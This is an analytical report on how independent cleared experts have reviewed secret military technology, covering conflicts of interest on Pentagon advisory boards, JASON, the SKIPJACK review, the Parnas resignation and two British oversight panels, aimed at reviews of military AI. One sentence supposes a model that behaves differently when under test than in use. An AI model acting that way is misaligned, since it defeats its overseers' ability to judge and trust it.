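Earlier boards had similar problems. In the weeks around the invasion of Iraq, the Center for Public Integrity's *Advisors of influence* (2003) found that at least nine of the 30 members had ties to companies that had won more than $76 billion in defence contracts in two years. Richard Perle resigned as chairman over alleged conflicts of interest but stayed on the board. By these counts, the share of members with such ties has risen from about a third to about a half, although the two investigations defined ties slightly differently.

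### Advisers who stay out of contracts

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which published its final report in March 2021. The commission urged the government to double its spending on AI research, reaching $32 billion a year by 2026. According to Senator Elizabeth Warren, Schmidt and his business partners had invested more than $2 billion in AI companies. His venture capital firm had backed Rebellion Defense and Duality Technologies. The Air Force selected Rebellion to compete for work worth up to $950 million, and Duality won contracts from a Pentagon research agency while Schmidt chaired the commission.

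Schmidt had also led the Defense Innovation Board, an earlier panel whose members could visit and question almost anyone at the Pentagon, except about the most secret programmes. Warren asked whether he had received any ethics waivers, but her letter does not establish that he broke the law. He had told the government about at least one personal investment, in the logistics company Beacon, but the public only later learned of its connection to his work.

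The commission may have been right about research spending, and many people without AI investments agreed with it. But its advice was so broad that Schmidt could probably have profited from it while complying with the conflict-of-interest law. Readers could examine the commission's reasons in its published report, but not its reasons for the secret recommendations, which Schmidt said had a similar effect on spending.

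In June 2025 the US Army commissioned four technology executives as officers, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists: Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Shyam Sankar of Palantir, and Bob McGrew and Kevin Weil, who have both left OpenAI. The Army says they have no conflict of interest because they have no say in its contracts, *What Big Tech's Band of Execs Will Do in the Army* reports. But an officer who persuades the Army that it needs more headsets or data-mining software may help a supplier more than one who votes on a single contract. Meta announced a partnership with Anduril to seek military work the month before Bosworth joined, though the timing may have been a coincidence.

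In autumn 2026 the Pentagon gave Elon Musk and Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, roles connected with Project Meridian, a study of autonomous and AI-powered weapons. McQue and Bowman (2026) point out in *Elon Musk and Palmer Luckey's new Pentagon roles raise ethics worries* that SpaceX and Anduril could both benefit from the study's recommendations. Neither man is an independent expert, but their appointments suggest that the Pentagon would be unlikely to reject a professor for having received cloud credits from a company.

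### The merged science board

The Pentagon's scientific advisers have more of the knowledge an AI review needs. In January 2026 Hegseth merged the Defense Science Board, founded in 1956, with the newer Defense Innovation Board. The Department of War's *War Department Boards Merge to Form New Science, Technology and Innovation Board* (2026) said the change would replace slow, overlapping groups. By late May the new board had 33 members, according to the Department of War, and 15 had doctorates.

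ExecutiveGov reports that the chair, Milan Nikolich, and another member, James Gosler, came from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. The laboratory is part of a university but does a lot of work for the Pentagon. RedState's *Hegseth Expands Elite Defense Science Board With Battle-Tested Warriors and Tech Titans* (2026), a friendly account in a conservative outlet, mentions the former acting defense secretary Christopher Miller and Steven Walker, who once ran DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. It also mentions Shaun Maguire, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia who has backed AI and space companies. The board therefore includes people who depend on government money, people who invest in suppliers, and some members with neither tie.

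The board's members can't choose their own investigations. Under the Department of War's *Science, Technology and Innovation Board Charter*, they respond to written tasks from the defense secretary, the deputy secretary or the under secretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael. They send their advice through Michael's office. A Pentagon official approves every agenda and can end a meeting, and the department can change the membership to suit the work. If the board studied whether the Pentagon had been right to drop Anthropic, its report would go through Michael, who had argued for dropping the company.

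The charter also bars the board from advising on individual purchases. This keeps members like Maguire away from decisions about companies they may have invested in. But it also makes the board poorly suited to assess a particular agreement with OpenAI or Google, even if it picks members with no ties to either. Its first tasks concerned a missile test site in the Pacific and the way the Pentagon delivers software.

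### Current knowledge

Defenders of these appointments can argue that people with no ties may not know enough. Grassley acknowledges that agencies probably choose special government employees for the expertise they gain in outside work. Congress created the category so the government could hire specialists without making them quit their other jobs. In AI, an academic who refuses company credits may have to experiment on smaller models and could miss problems that appear only in larger ones.

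How much this matters depends on the task. Someone who measures how often a model misreads intelligence reports needs a good sample and correct answers to compare with the model's, but doesn't need to know how the company trained it. A reviewer judging whether a company's monitoring would catch a model that behaved differently under test needs much more recent experience, and it may be worth accepting a small tie to get it. The Pentagon could also let people with larger ties explain the technology without letting them decide whether it is safe.

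Former employees such as Khlaaf have some independence and some inside knowledge. But people who leave a company may keep their shares for years, and even if they sell them all, their knowledge soon goes out of date. The Pentagon would then have to keep replacing them with people who had recently left the companies under review.

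## What happened when outside experts were given access before?

The Pentagon and the National Security Agency (NSA) have shown secrets to outside scientists many times. Four American cases are documented well enough to compare: the JASON advisory group, a 1985 panel on missile-defence software, a 1987 study of laser and particle-beam weapons, and a 1993 review of a secret cipher. In each case, outsiders had to judge a technology that its owners wanted to use and the public could not inspect, though none involved a modern AI model.

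### JASON

JASON began as a group of physicists who spent the summer of 1960 working on Cold War military problems. Its members, known as Jasons, hold security clearances but keep their university jobs. Government agencies order studies and pay for them through a nonprofit manager, currently the MITRE Corporation. Members earn a daily fee. The Jasons choose their own new members. A defense secretary who dislikes their advice can cut off their funding but can't replace them with friendlier people the way Hegseth replaced members of the Defense Policy Board.

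In March 1967, four Jasons, Freeman Dyson, Robert Gomer, Steven Weinberg and Courtenay Wright, finished a secret report on whether small nuclear weapons would help American forces in the Vietnam War. *Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia* concluded that they would do little good against an enemy spread over a wide area. The American forces were concentrated in large bases, so if the enemy obtained similar weapons and replied in kind, the United States could, in the worst case, lose almost all its ability to fight in Vietnam.

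None of the four authors stood to make money from the answer, but they did have a preference. Weinberg later admitted that they had expected roughly these conclusions from the beginning, and that he would not otherwise have helped to write the report, for ethical reasons that they left out of it. Their argument doesn't depend on that preference, and a general who wanted to use the weapons could have checked each step. The public couldn't check it until 2002, 35 years later, when a freedom-of-information request by the Nautilus Institute, a research organisation, got the report declassified.

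The report's effect is hard to judge. Seymour Deitchman, who worked for the organisation that then managed JASON, said that as far as he knew, talk of using nuclear weapons in the war stopped afterwards. Gordon MacDonald, a JASON member, recalled that the report had a major effect on President Johnson and his defense secretary, Robert McNamara. But Deitchman and MacDonald were both close to JASON, and nobody has shown how seriously the government was considering nuclear weapons before the report.

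JASON also helped plan an electronic barrier of sensors to detect North Vietnamese troops and supplies moving south. When this work became public, members were attacked for it. Somebody burned down MacDonald's garage, and protesters called the physicist Richard Garwin a "baby killer". Some Jasons who opposed the war left the group.

JASON members have little control over what happens to their reports. The agency that orders a study owns the result, and about half of the group's work is secret (Defense One, *The Pentagon Is Killing a Key Independent-Research Program*). Agencies sometimes withhold unclassified reports too. The Department of Agriculture refused to release one on estimating crop production, saying it was part of the department's internal deliberations (Aftergood, 2019, *Pentagon Cancels Contract for JASON Advisory Panel*). DARPA gave a similar reason for withholding an unclassified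 report called *Counterspace*, and added that the report contained export-controlled information (Aftergood, 2019, *Congress Members Speak Up for JASONs*).

Unwelcome findings do sometimes become public. After American diplomats in Cuba fell ill, JASON wrote a report for the State Department, now public, which concluded that the sounds the diplomats had recorded probably came from crickets rather than a microwave weapon.

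### How JASON nearly closed

JASON has twice come close to losing its funding. In 2002 DARPA, then its main sponsor, wanted to pick three new members. The group refused, and DARPA cut ties with it. Physics World's *Last-minute intervention saves JASON government advisory panel from closure* (2019) reports that the two sides settled the dispute by changing JASON's management so that MITRE answered to a more senior Pentagon office. JASON kept the right to choose its own members only because someone else in the Pentagon was willing to fund it.

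The second threat came on 28 March 2019, three days before JASON's five-year contract expired, when the Pentagon cancelled its plans for a new one. In a letter to MITRE, the Pentagon said its research and engineering office now needed only one study instead of several. The old contract had also allowed other agencies to order studies, and JASON was set up to do 10 to 15 a year, so a contract for one study would not have kept it going.

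The Pentagon said its decision made economic sense. Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists suspected that JASON's disagreements with government policy had played a part, but even the official who explained the contract to him did not know the reason.

The National Nuclear Security Administration, which is responsible for American nuclear warheads, wanted JASON's advice on the stockpile and rescued the group with the offer of a temporary contract in April. Defense Daily's *NNSA Extends JASONs Contract for One Year* put the contract's value at $5 million. Members of Congress from both parties protested to the Pentagon, and Congress then directed it to reach a new arrangement with JASON. The Federation of American Scientists (2019) noted that lawmakers expected the acquisition office to manage the contract, rather than the research office that had dropped it. The Pentagon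 still requested no money for JASON in the next budget, so the House of Representatives added $3 million, the Federation reported.

JASON still exists, though its long-term contract is uncertain. In February 2021 MITRE, the only bidder, won a new contract worth up to $47 million. In March 2026 the Pentagon ordered another year of management support for $7 million, according to HigherGov (2026), a site that tracks government contracts. The main contract was due to expire on 27 August. HigherGov's *Sources Sought for JASON Recompete* shows that in May the Pentagon was looking for a nonprofit or university research centre to manage the group, which it described as about 70 scholars. The Pentagon does not seem to have announced a winner by early December, but the order for management support runs until 28 February 2027.

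It is also unclear which office is now in charge. The Pentagon's 2021 announcement named the acquisition office, but HigherGov lists Emil Michael's research and engineering office.

### Five cryptographers and a secret cipher

JASON writes for officials, but the 1993 review of a cipher called SKIPJACK was meant for the public. The government wanted people to trust a product they could not examine.

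In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a chip called Clipper, which would encrypt phone calls but let the police listen with a court order. The NSA designed the chip's secret cipher, SKIPJACK. Each chip had its own permanent key, and the government split a copy of that key between two agencies, an arrangement called key escrow. At the start of every call, the chip sent a block of data called the law enforcement access field, which contained a temporary key for that call, encrypted with the chip's permanent key. Police who had intercepted a call could ask the two agencies for their halves of the permanent key, use it to recover the temporary key, and decrypt the conversation.

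Some cryptographers suspected that SKIPJACK also contained a hidden trap door. The president therefore directed that respected outside experts be allowed to study the cipher and publish their findings. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's standards agency, invited 11 people, who had to get a security clearance and agree not to reveal the details of how the cipher worked. Gomes (1993) reported in *Critics Belittle Data Security Probe* that six declined.

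The five who accepted were Ernest Brickell of Sandia, the nuclear weapons laboratory; Dorothy Denning of Georgetown University; Stephen Kent of BBN Communications; David Maher of AT&T; and Walter Tuchman of Amperif, a computer company. Their report does not mention a fee.

AT&T had a financial interest in the result. It had redesigned a telephone encryption device around the Clipper chip, and in return the government had agreed to buy a large number of the devices at more than $1,000 each, according to *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011). Maher kept working on that device during the review. AT&T also managed Sandia, Brickell's employer, for the government at the time, though not for profit. Only Denning worked for a university. The reviewers' report mentioned Maher's work on the device but did not discuss it as a conflict of interest.

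*SKIPJACK Review Interim Report* (Brickell, Denning and colleagues, 1993) describes how a group of outside experts examined SKIPJACK, a secret NSA cipher. The group met for three days in June and three in July, at a research centre in Maryland that did secret work for the government. The cipher's designer explained every feature of it, and the head of the NSA's evaluation team went through the agency's own attempts to break it. Between the meetings, Denning ran tests on a supercomputer at the NSA, which the agency's staff helped to program, to check whether the cipher's output looked random and whether some keys were weaker than others. Denning also looked for weaknesses to differential cryptanalysis, in which an attacker compares how small changes in the original message alter the encrypted one. Kent, another member of the group, compared SKIPJACK with other secret NSA ciphers.

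Brickell and colleagues did not have time to repeat the NSA's evaluation, in which dozens of people had tried to break the cipher, many of them for at least a year. They acknowledged this and said they had concentrated on reviewing how the NSA had done its work. Their verdict therefore rested largely on the NSA's honesty and competence, which the critics doubted.

The reviewers found "no significant risk" that anyone could break SKIPJACK by a shortcut. Without one, an attacker would have to try every possible key. SKIPJACK's keys were 80 bits long, compared with 56 bits for DES, the standard cipher of the day. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so SKIPJACK had 2<sup>24</sup>, or almost 17 million, times as many as DES. The reviewers assumed that the cost of computing would halve every 18 months. At that rate, it would take 24 halvings, or 36 years, before breaking SKIPJACK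 cost as much as breaking DES did in 1993.

Brickell and colleagues also said that the cipher would be just as strong if everyone knew how it worked. The government needed to keep it secret for other reasons, such as stopping people from building devices that used SKIPJACK without giving the police a way in.

Jim Bidzos, who ran a company that sold competing encryption, complained that the reviewers were looking at only part of the system and that there were "a million other places" to interfere with it. He was right that the review's scope was narrow.

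### The flaw outside the cipher

Less than a year later, Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, found a serious fault without seeing any of the secret design. After he wrote a fair summary of an NSA briefing, the NSA invited him to its headquarters and gave him sample cards containing a chip from the same family as Clipper. To his surprise, the agency agreed to let him publish his results.

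Blaze wanted to know what stopped people from using the cipher without giving the police a way in. The receiving chip would not decrypt a call until it received an access field that looked valid. But it did not have the sender's permanent key, so it could not check whether the police could use the field. It could only verify a 16-bit checksum calculated partly from the key for that call. A 16-bit checksum has only 65,536 possible values, so a user who tried one meaningless field after another could expect to find one the chip would accept after about that many attempts. The callers would then have the full protection of SKIPJACK, and the police could not recover the call's key.

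The New York Times (1994) explained that the flaw did not help eavesdroppers but could make Clipper no more useful to the government than encryption already on the market. NIST (1994) replied that the system still met its basic objective of giving users secure communications while letting the police carry out lawful wiretaps. That was true as long as users did not tamper with the access field, but the criminals whom the police most wanted to hear had the best reason to tamper with it.

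Blaze had done black-box testing, which means studying a system only through its inputs and outputs. The five cleared reviewers had known more than he did, because NSA staff had briefed them on the access field in June 1993. They had planned to assess the field in a final report on the whole system, but parts of that system were still being designed, and the final report seems never to have appeared.

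Blaze worked for AT&T, which was selling the product. Some AT&T executives could not understand why a researcher would publish the flaw, but the managers of Bell Labs defended him. He was independent because his employer let its scientists publish and the agency had agreed to publication in advance. Without those permissions, an expert with no ties to AT&T might have found the same flaw and had to keep quiet.

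Clipper failed anyway. Blaze thinks his paper may have hastened its failure, but he also thinks people would not have paid for special chips when software could encrypt their calls almost for free.

The NSA declassified SKIPJACK on 24 June 1998, which allowed outsiders to check the reviewers' verdict. Biham, Biryukov and colleagues had their first observations ready the next day, after several hours of work (*Cryptanalysis of SkipJack-4XOR*, 1998). SKIPJACK scrambles a message in 32 rounds. *Cryptanalysis of Skipjack Reduced to 31 Rounds Using Impossible Differentials* (Biham, Biryukov and Shamir, 2005) later showed how to break a 31-round version faster than by trying every key. Nobody seems to have published a working shortcut against all 32 rounds.

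The five reviewers were therefore right about the cipher, as far as anyone can tell, and there is no sign that Maher's job distorted the result. But they gave the public no idea how thin the safety margin was. They may not have known, since the technique behind the 31-round attack became public only around 1998. Publishing the cipher let many more people look for weaknesses for as long as they liked, without relying on the NSA's account of its own tests.

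### Physicists assess laser weapons

In March 1983 President Reagan called for a defence that would make nuclear missiles obsolete. Many of the proposals relied on directed-energy weapons, which would destroy missiles with lasers or particle beams. The American Physical Society (APS), which later produced the 2003 boost-phase study, organised a study of whether such weapons could work.

Nicolaas Bloembergen of Harvard, who had won a Nobel prize for his work on lasers, and Kumar Patel of Bell Labs led the group. Its members came from universities, companies and military laboratories, including the Air Force Weapons Laboratory. They had clearances, and the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization (SDIO), the Pentagon office that ran Reagan's programme, arranged classified briefings for them. The APS sponsored the work, and private foundations appear to have paid for most of it.

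The physicists concluded that most of the crucial parts of such a weapon had to improve by several orders of magnitude (factors of ten). For example, one type of chemical laser had produced more than 200 kilowatts, but a useful weapon would need at least a hundred times as much power in a well-focused beam. The group did not say that the weapons were impossible, but it estimated that even in the best circumstances, it would take a decade or more of intensive research to make an informed decision about whether they would be effective.

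Secret access probably helped these physicists more than it would have helped the 2003 group, because an outsider could not have calculated from public facts how powerful the Pentagon's best laser was or how far its beam spread.

The group finished its report in the autumn of 1986, but the government took about seven months to check it for secrets, so the public did not see it until April 1987. Meanwhile, the defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, was pushing to deploy the first part of a missile shield early, and members of Congress had to debate this without the best independent assessment of Reagan's programme. The delay may not have made much difference, because Weinberger's first stage would have used rockets, not beams, to hit the missiles. The SDIO called the physicists' conclusions too pessimistic, but it did not build a beam weapon that could defend the country in the following decade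 or since.

### David Parnas resigns

A missile shield would also need software to track thousands of objects, pick out the warheads and assign weapons to them. In 1985 the SDIO recruited nine people to advise it on this problem at $1,000 a day, according to The New York Times' *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible* (1985). One was David Parnas, an American professor at the University of Victoria in Canada. He had a secret clearance and had consulted for the Naval Research Laboratory since 1972. He had worked on military aircraft software for more than eight years and had no general objection to defence research.

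Parnas resigned on 28 June, about two months after the SDIO approached him, and sent it eight short essays. The Los Angeles Times' *Doubting Consultant Quits ‘Star Wars’ Panel* called his resignation the first known case of a scientist leaving the programme. *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985) starts with the difference between software and older kinds of engineering. If the load on a bridge increases slightly, the bridge bends slightly more, so engineers can test it at a few loads and trust their calculations for the rest. A program can be in an enormous number of separate states, and a tiny change in the input can make it do something completely different. Nobody can test all the states, and the mathematics that works for bridges does not apply.

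Programmers deal with this problem by using the software in realistic conditions and fixing what goes wrong. Parnas recalled that the Navy sent programmers to its ships by helicopter, and that trucks carrying computers in Vietnam had debugging notes on their walls. This would not be possible with a missile shield. The enemy would choose the decoys and could knock out parts of the computer network, so the designers could not know what conditions to prepare for. They could not test the software realistically short of a nuclear war, which would be over before anyone could correct a mistake. Parnas claimed to have proved that nobody could ever have good reason to trust the software, but not that it would fail.

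He also thought that the panel's members had the wrong motives. By his later account, they hoped the programme would fund their own projects, and some argued that the government would spend the money whatever they said. In one of his eight essays, he rejected the argument that the programme was worth funding for its research even if the shield could not be built. Of the eight people who stayed on the panel, four worked at universities, two for the Office of Naval Research, one for the defence contractor ESL and one, a retired Air Force general, for a consulting firm. Several could expect to benefit if the Pentagon spent more on computer science, but that does not show that they gave dishonest advice.

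The others carried on as the Eastport Study Group, met on 17 days that summer, and published their reply in December. *Summer Study 1985* (1985) accepts much of what Parnas had said, calls battle management the "paramount strategic defense problem", and thanks him by name. It also warns that the Pentagon might not get reliable software "at any cost" if it designed the weapons before writing the software.

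The panel's solution was to redesign the whole shield. Earlier plans had relied on close coordination between all the weapons and sensors. If small groups of weapons could work mostly by themselves, their software would be simpler, and engineers could test a few groups and infer how the full system would perform. The panel concluded that the software would then be feasible with technology that could be developed in the next several years.

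Parnas disagreed. He replied that the separate groups would still need each other's data to track missiles and recognise decoys, and that the software for even one group would be very hard to get right.

The two sides also had different standards of success. Parnas took Reagan at his word and asked whether the country could rely on the shield enough to stop fearing nuclear weapons. The Eastport group thought a shield would be useful if it left Soviet planners unsure whether an attack would succeed, and it did not expect early versions to be nearly perfect. Both could have been right, because a shield too unreliable to trust with people's lives could still make an enemy doubt its attack would work. The United States never built the shield, so experience never settled the argument about its software.

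Unlike the cryptographers, Parnas was free to publish his reasons in full. The full panel had discussed only unclassified information, so his clearance did little to restrict him. His essays appeared in two journals, and he told a congressional committee in December that he would not trust the software (Gordon (1985), in *Scientist Assails 'Star Wars' Plan*). The essays also reached the White House, where Jack Matlock worked on Soviet affairs. The Reagan Library's *Matlock Chron (Approved/Disapproved) September 1985 (3/6)* (1985) lists Parnas's letter and essays among Matlock's papers. But the SDIO continued its research, and could cite the Eastport report when critics said the software was impossible.

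### What secret access changed

Access to secrets made the biggest difference to the physicists who studied laser weapons, because they needed to know how well the existing machines worked. The cryptographers could not have examined SKIPJACK without it, although outsiders learned more once the NSA published the cipher. Parnas and Blaze hardly needed secrets. Parnas reasoned from the nature of software and the conditions of a nuclear war, and Blaze needed a device to experiment on and permission to report the results. The 1967 JASON study could have made much of its argument from public facts, but the scientists' clearances and connections got it in front of people who were planning the war.

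None of the experts was completely independent. JASON came closest to lasting independence because it chose its own members and had several customers. When the Pentagon tried to drop it, another agency had a reason to pay for its work. The APS owned its study, so it could publish findings that the SDIO disliked, but only after the government had finished its review. Parnas kept his independence by leaving, and he still had his university salary. The SKIPJACK reviewers were the least independent because they relied on the agency they were checking, the NSA, for computers, programmers and an account of its own tests.

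The worst omission in the SKIPJACK review came from the review's scope, not from bias. If NIST had replaced Maher with a professor who had never dealt with AT&T, the group would still have reported on the cipher first and left the access field for later. Scope also limited the Eastport group. The SDIO asked it to "devise" a way to manage the battle and to recommend research, which assumed that a solution existed. Parnas had to leave the panel to answer fully whether anyone should trust the result. Similarly, if the Pentagon asked a fully independent expert to measure the accuracy of the AI model inside Maven, the expert could answer honestly and still miss a dangerous fault in how the software displays the model's output.

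These cases can't show how often outside reviews succeed, because they are well known only as a result of a public argument or the eventual release of documents. A JASON study that stopped a bad project may still be secret, and so may one that an agency ignored. Nobody would have known about the gap in the SKIPJACK review if the NSA had lent Blaze the cards on condition that he keep the results to himself. The cases are better evidence about how reviews go wrong, since a single case can show that a kind of mistake is possible, whether it is common or rare.

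## Which arrangements protect a cleared expert's independence?

JASON was more independent than the SKIPJACK reviewers, largely because of terms settled before the experts saw any secrets. Six choices matter most: who appoints the experts, who pays them, who can dismiss them, what they may demand to see, who decides what to publish, and where an expert who disagrees can take objections. Each protection has a drawback, usually delay, expense or a smaller pool of experts.

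Two British panels have made these choices very differently. Members of one see many secrets about surveillance, and the other advises the Ministry of Defence on AI, though neither panel tests the AI models that armed forces use.

### Two British panels

The Technology Advisory Panel serves the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge who oversees how about 600 British public bodies use powers such as phone tapping. These bodies include the intelligence agencies MI5, MI6 and GCHQ. The UK's *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* requires the commissioner to have a panel that advises on how new technology affects these powers and how to use them while intruding less on people's privacy.

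Panel members advise the judges who approve surveillance warrants, and join inspections to explain the technology. In 2024 they took part in inspections at all three agencies, according to the *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025), from the commissioner's office (IPCO). Their advice can't bind the judges, according to IPCO's web page *Technology Advisory Panel*. The panel must also stay out of law, party politics and moral philosophy, under the remit in IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s Annual Report 2019*. The commissioner and the panel's chair agreed a working protocol in 2019 and another in January 2022, covering the panel's structure, functions and relationship with the office.

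Muffy Calder, a computer scientist at the University of Glasgow, chairs the panel. According to Computer Weekly's *Watching the watchers*, it had six members in 2025, three of them academics and three with backgrounds in the defence industry or the intelligence services. The website now lists five. Each member has a contract for 20 days a year. The first chair, Sir Bernard Silverman, estimated that the members' combined work in 2019 was equivalent to about one full-time job. The three agencies had a combined budget of £4.5 billion in 2024–25.

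The Ministry of Defence set up its AI Ethics Advisory Panel in 2021, and no Act of Parliament requires it to exist. The panel advises on the ministry's ethical principles for AI and how to put them into practice, but it can't make decisions. Under its terms of reference, the permanent secretary, the ministry's most senior civil servant, chairs the panel, and four other defence officials sit on it. Outside members spend about two hours a quarter on its work.

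By December 2025 the ethics panel had met 11 times. If every meeting lasted 90 minutes, as the eleventh did, its members had met for about 16.5 hours in nearly five years.

### Who appoints the experts

An official who wants a system to pass its review can invite experts who will probably approve of it, so the usual protection is to let somebody else choose them. On the technology panel, members discuss which skills they need, the chair advises, and the commissioner, a judge, makes the final decision and sends the invitations. Nobody can apply. The agencies under inspection have no formal say, so the process resembles JASON's choice of its own members, except that a judge has the final decision.

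The drawback is a narrow pool of candidates. Computer Weekly found that at least two of the three members from outside universities had made careers in GCHQ, and one had worked for the arms manufacturer BAE Systems. Critics think the panel is too close to the agencies to be objective. Calder answers that the members are there for their expertise and don't represent anyone.

The agencies can also influence appointments through security clearance. The commissioner's office, IPCO, once wanted to hire Eric Kind, an expert on the 2016 Act, as its head of investigations. MI5, which he would have investigated, objected that his work with privacy groups raised doubts about whether he could be trusted with secrets. The Home Office refused him clearance and IPCO dropped the appointment, although a court found the refusal unfair. Letting a judge choose the experts is therefore not enough to protect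 their independence if the agency under review can influence their vetting.

The Ministry of Defence chooses its own ethics advisers, by invitation only. The members listed in Ministry of Defence (2024) included Nick Colosimo, an engineer at BAE Systems, and Darrell Jaya-Ratnam, the managing director of DIEM Analytics. But the ministry has also invited critics such as Richard Moyes, who runs Article 36, a group that campaigns for limits on weapons. The bigger problem is that the chair also advises ministers on the policy under discussion. By contrast, the civilian AI panel set up by GDS, the government's digital service, has an independent chair and 14 outside members. It first met in March 2026.

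In the United States, the National Academies, a private organisation that advises the government on science, pick their own study committees. A 1997 law requires them to publish the names of proposed members and let the public comment. They must also do their best to avoid appointing anyone with a relevant conflict of interest, unless they decide that the conflict is unavoidable and disclose it. These rules suit a field like AI, in which many of the best-informed people have financial ties to companies, because the public at least learns about those ties. However, the process takes weeks and may put off practitioners who do not want their names linked to secret work.

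### Who pays them

A fee can make an expert reluctant to upset whoever pays it, but British fees seem too small to be much of a worry. IPCO pays its technology panel a daily rate. The chair of the Technical Advisory Board, a separate Home Office board on surveillance technology, gets £400 a day, according to the board's *Terms of Reference* (2022). A panel member who worked 20 days a year at that rate would earn £8,000, which most professors could manage without.

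The budget of the whole office matters more. The home secretary signs many of the warrants that the commissioner's judges check, and decides how much money the commissioner gets. The law requires the minister to provide the staff and facilities he or she "considers necessary". The budget for 2025–26 was £15.31 million, about 4 per cent less than the year before, although applications for communications data (records of who contacted whom) had risen by 31.5 per cent since 2020. The commissioner, Sir Brian Leveson, warned that further cuts could mean fewer or less thorough inspections. There is no sign that the government meant the cut as a punishment, but a minister who disliked the inspectors could weaken them this way without dismissing anyone.

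Experts also have other sources of income. Members of the technology panel publish theirs in a register. In IPCO's *Technology Advisory Panel’s Register of Interests* (2025), Daryl Burns, a former GCHQ official, declared advisory roles at two security companies, Arqit and Trust Stamp. An earlier edition, IPCO's *TAP members register of interests January 2023* (2023), listed a Cambridge member's research funding from Huawei and BT.

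The register is useful but lacks detail, and it gives no amounts. In it, John Davies describes his company, Cheltenham Systems, as a consultancy that takes on a range of ad hoc commissions. Computer Weekly reports that the company supports law enforcement and national security bodies, the kind of organisation the panel helps to inspect, but that information is not in the register. IPCO also seems not to have updated the register between January 2023 and July 2025, although at least two members joined in that time.

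Members of the ethics panel must declare conflicts of interest before they take part. The permanent secretary decides whether a conflict rules someone out, and under the panel's terms the conflicts are to be published. At a House of Lords committee hearing in April 2023, Lord Browne, a former defence secretary, questioned how well this worked. He said that some members' interests were very obvious and that members from industry might well have interests too, but that any interests the academics had were much harder to see. He wanted to know whether anyone had asked the members about their interests, and whether the ministry had funded any of the academics' research.

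Mariarosaria Taddeo, an Oxford ethicist on the panel, replied that these were very good questions for the ministry to answer. Drone Wars UK, which campaigns against armed drones, points out in *MoD’s AI ethics panel expert tells Lord’s Committee* (2023) that the ministry's science laboratory funds some of Taddeo's research. She still criticised the panel in public, but such funding might have influenced a more cautious member. A published list would have let the Lords check for that themselves.

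The United States keeps experts away from company money on a larger scale through federally funded research and development centres. These are nonprofit or university organisations that each work mainly for one government sponsor. The Institute for Defense Analyses, which managed the Pentagon's weapons test data, runs several. Purchasing rules require the centres to be objective and free of organisational conflicts of interest, and forbid them to compete with companies for ordinary government contracts. Their agreements last up to five years and can be renewed, which is long enough to hire permanent staff. But a centre that upsets its sponsor may lose most of its income, so the rules give it much more independence from suppliers than from the Pentagon.

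### Who can dismiss them

Under section 247 of the 2016 Act (*Members of the Panel*), members of the technology panel serve according to the terms of their appointment. The Act lists no grounds for dismissal. The first members got three-year terms, and when four of those terms ended in January 2021, the office offered all four members an extension. A renewable term lets an employer quietly drop a critic by not renewing the appointment. A single longer term would prevent that, but the office would lose good members sooner and keep poor ones for longer.

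The Ministry of Defence can sideline its ethics advisers without dismissing them, by holding fewer meetings. The permanent secretary chaired the panel's first meeting, but a less senior official had taken over by the fifth, which was held in April 2023, ten months after the fourth. The December 2025 meeting also came ten months after the one before it. The Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025) show that the chief scientific adviser stood in as chair that day, that the ministry had not confirmed a future chair, and that members asked to meet more often.

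It is unclear whether they have met since. Drone Wars UK's *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing* reports that the ministry has replaced the panel with an "AI Expert Advisory Group". The ministry does not seem to have announced this, and in August 2026 its website still described the ethics panel as active.

American law offers more protection on paper. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board is a federal agency that reviews counterterrorism programmes and has access to classified information about them. Its five members serve six-year terms, the Senate has to confirm them, and no more than three may belong to the same party. On 27 January 2025 President Trump removed all three Democratic members. One was Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist and the kind of outside technical expert that a review of military AI would need. Only one member was left,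 and the board needs three to take formal decisions.

Felten and another of the three, Travis LeBlanc, sued. The law gives members fixed terms but does not say when a president may remove them, and the two sides disagreed about how to interpret that omission. On 21 May Judge Reggie Walton ruled for the members, reasoning that they could not check the executive if the president could remove them at will. An appeals court suspended the ruling on 1 July, so the two stayed out of office while the government appealed.

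Fixed terms were tested in the United States and did not keep the board working. They still make it harder to get rid of a member unnoticed, since a president has to remove them openly. A law listing the permitted grounds for removal would be clearer, but it would protect an expert only if the courts were willing to enforce it.

### What they may demand to see

Experts who see only what the sponsor offers may never find out what is missing. The 2016 Act gives each member of the technology panel the same power as the commissioner's judges to demand documents, information and help. The panel has never used this power. Calder prefers to build trust with the agencies, which probably gets members better explanations than a legal demand would.

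One episode suggests that the commissioner's own legal powers are still worth having. In November 2023, inspectors examining the Foreign Office found references to documents they had not seen. The Foreign Office refused to hand them over, and on 3 July 2024 the foreign secretary confirmed the refusal, saying that the documents fell outside the commissioner's remit. No public body had refused the commissioner a document before. Leveson then used his legal powers to make a formal request to the next foreign secretary, and got the documents in September. The change of minister may have helped as much as the law, but an adviser without legal powers could only have asked again.

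A right to documents is less useful if the agency gives false answers. The BBC reported in June 2025 that MI5 had given IPCO false information, persuading it to soften a critical report about MI5's handling of a violent neo-Nazi agent. IPCO said MI5 had "misled" it. MI5 had also known since at least 2016 about serious problems with how its computer systems handled personal data, but had not told the commissioner or the home secretary. After the problems came to light, inspectors spent 48 days at MI5 over four visits in 2019, with the technology panel's help. For a military AI system, the equivalent would be to let experts run their own tests and read the logs, so they would not have to rely on briefings.

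The 2016 Act also forbids panel members to "unduly impede the operational effectiveness" of an intelligence service or the armed forces. A rule like that could stop an expert from taking a targeting system offline for a week of testing.

Access also depends on someone telling the experts that a decision is coming. The technology panel may give advice without being asked, but only on matters it knows about. In January 2025 the home secretary reportedly ordered Apple to give the authorities a way to reach its users' encrypted data. According to Computer Weekly, Leveson approved the order without consulting the panel. IPCO will neither confirm nor deny that the order exists.

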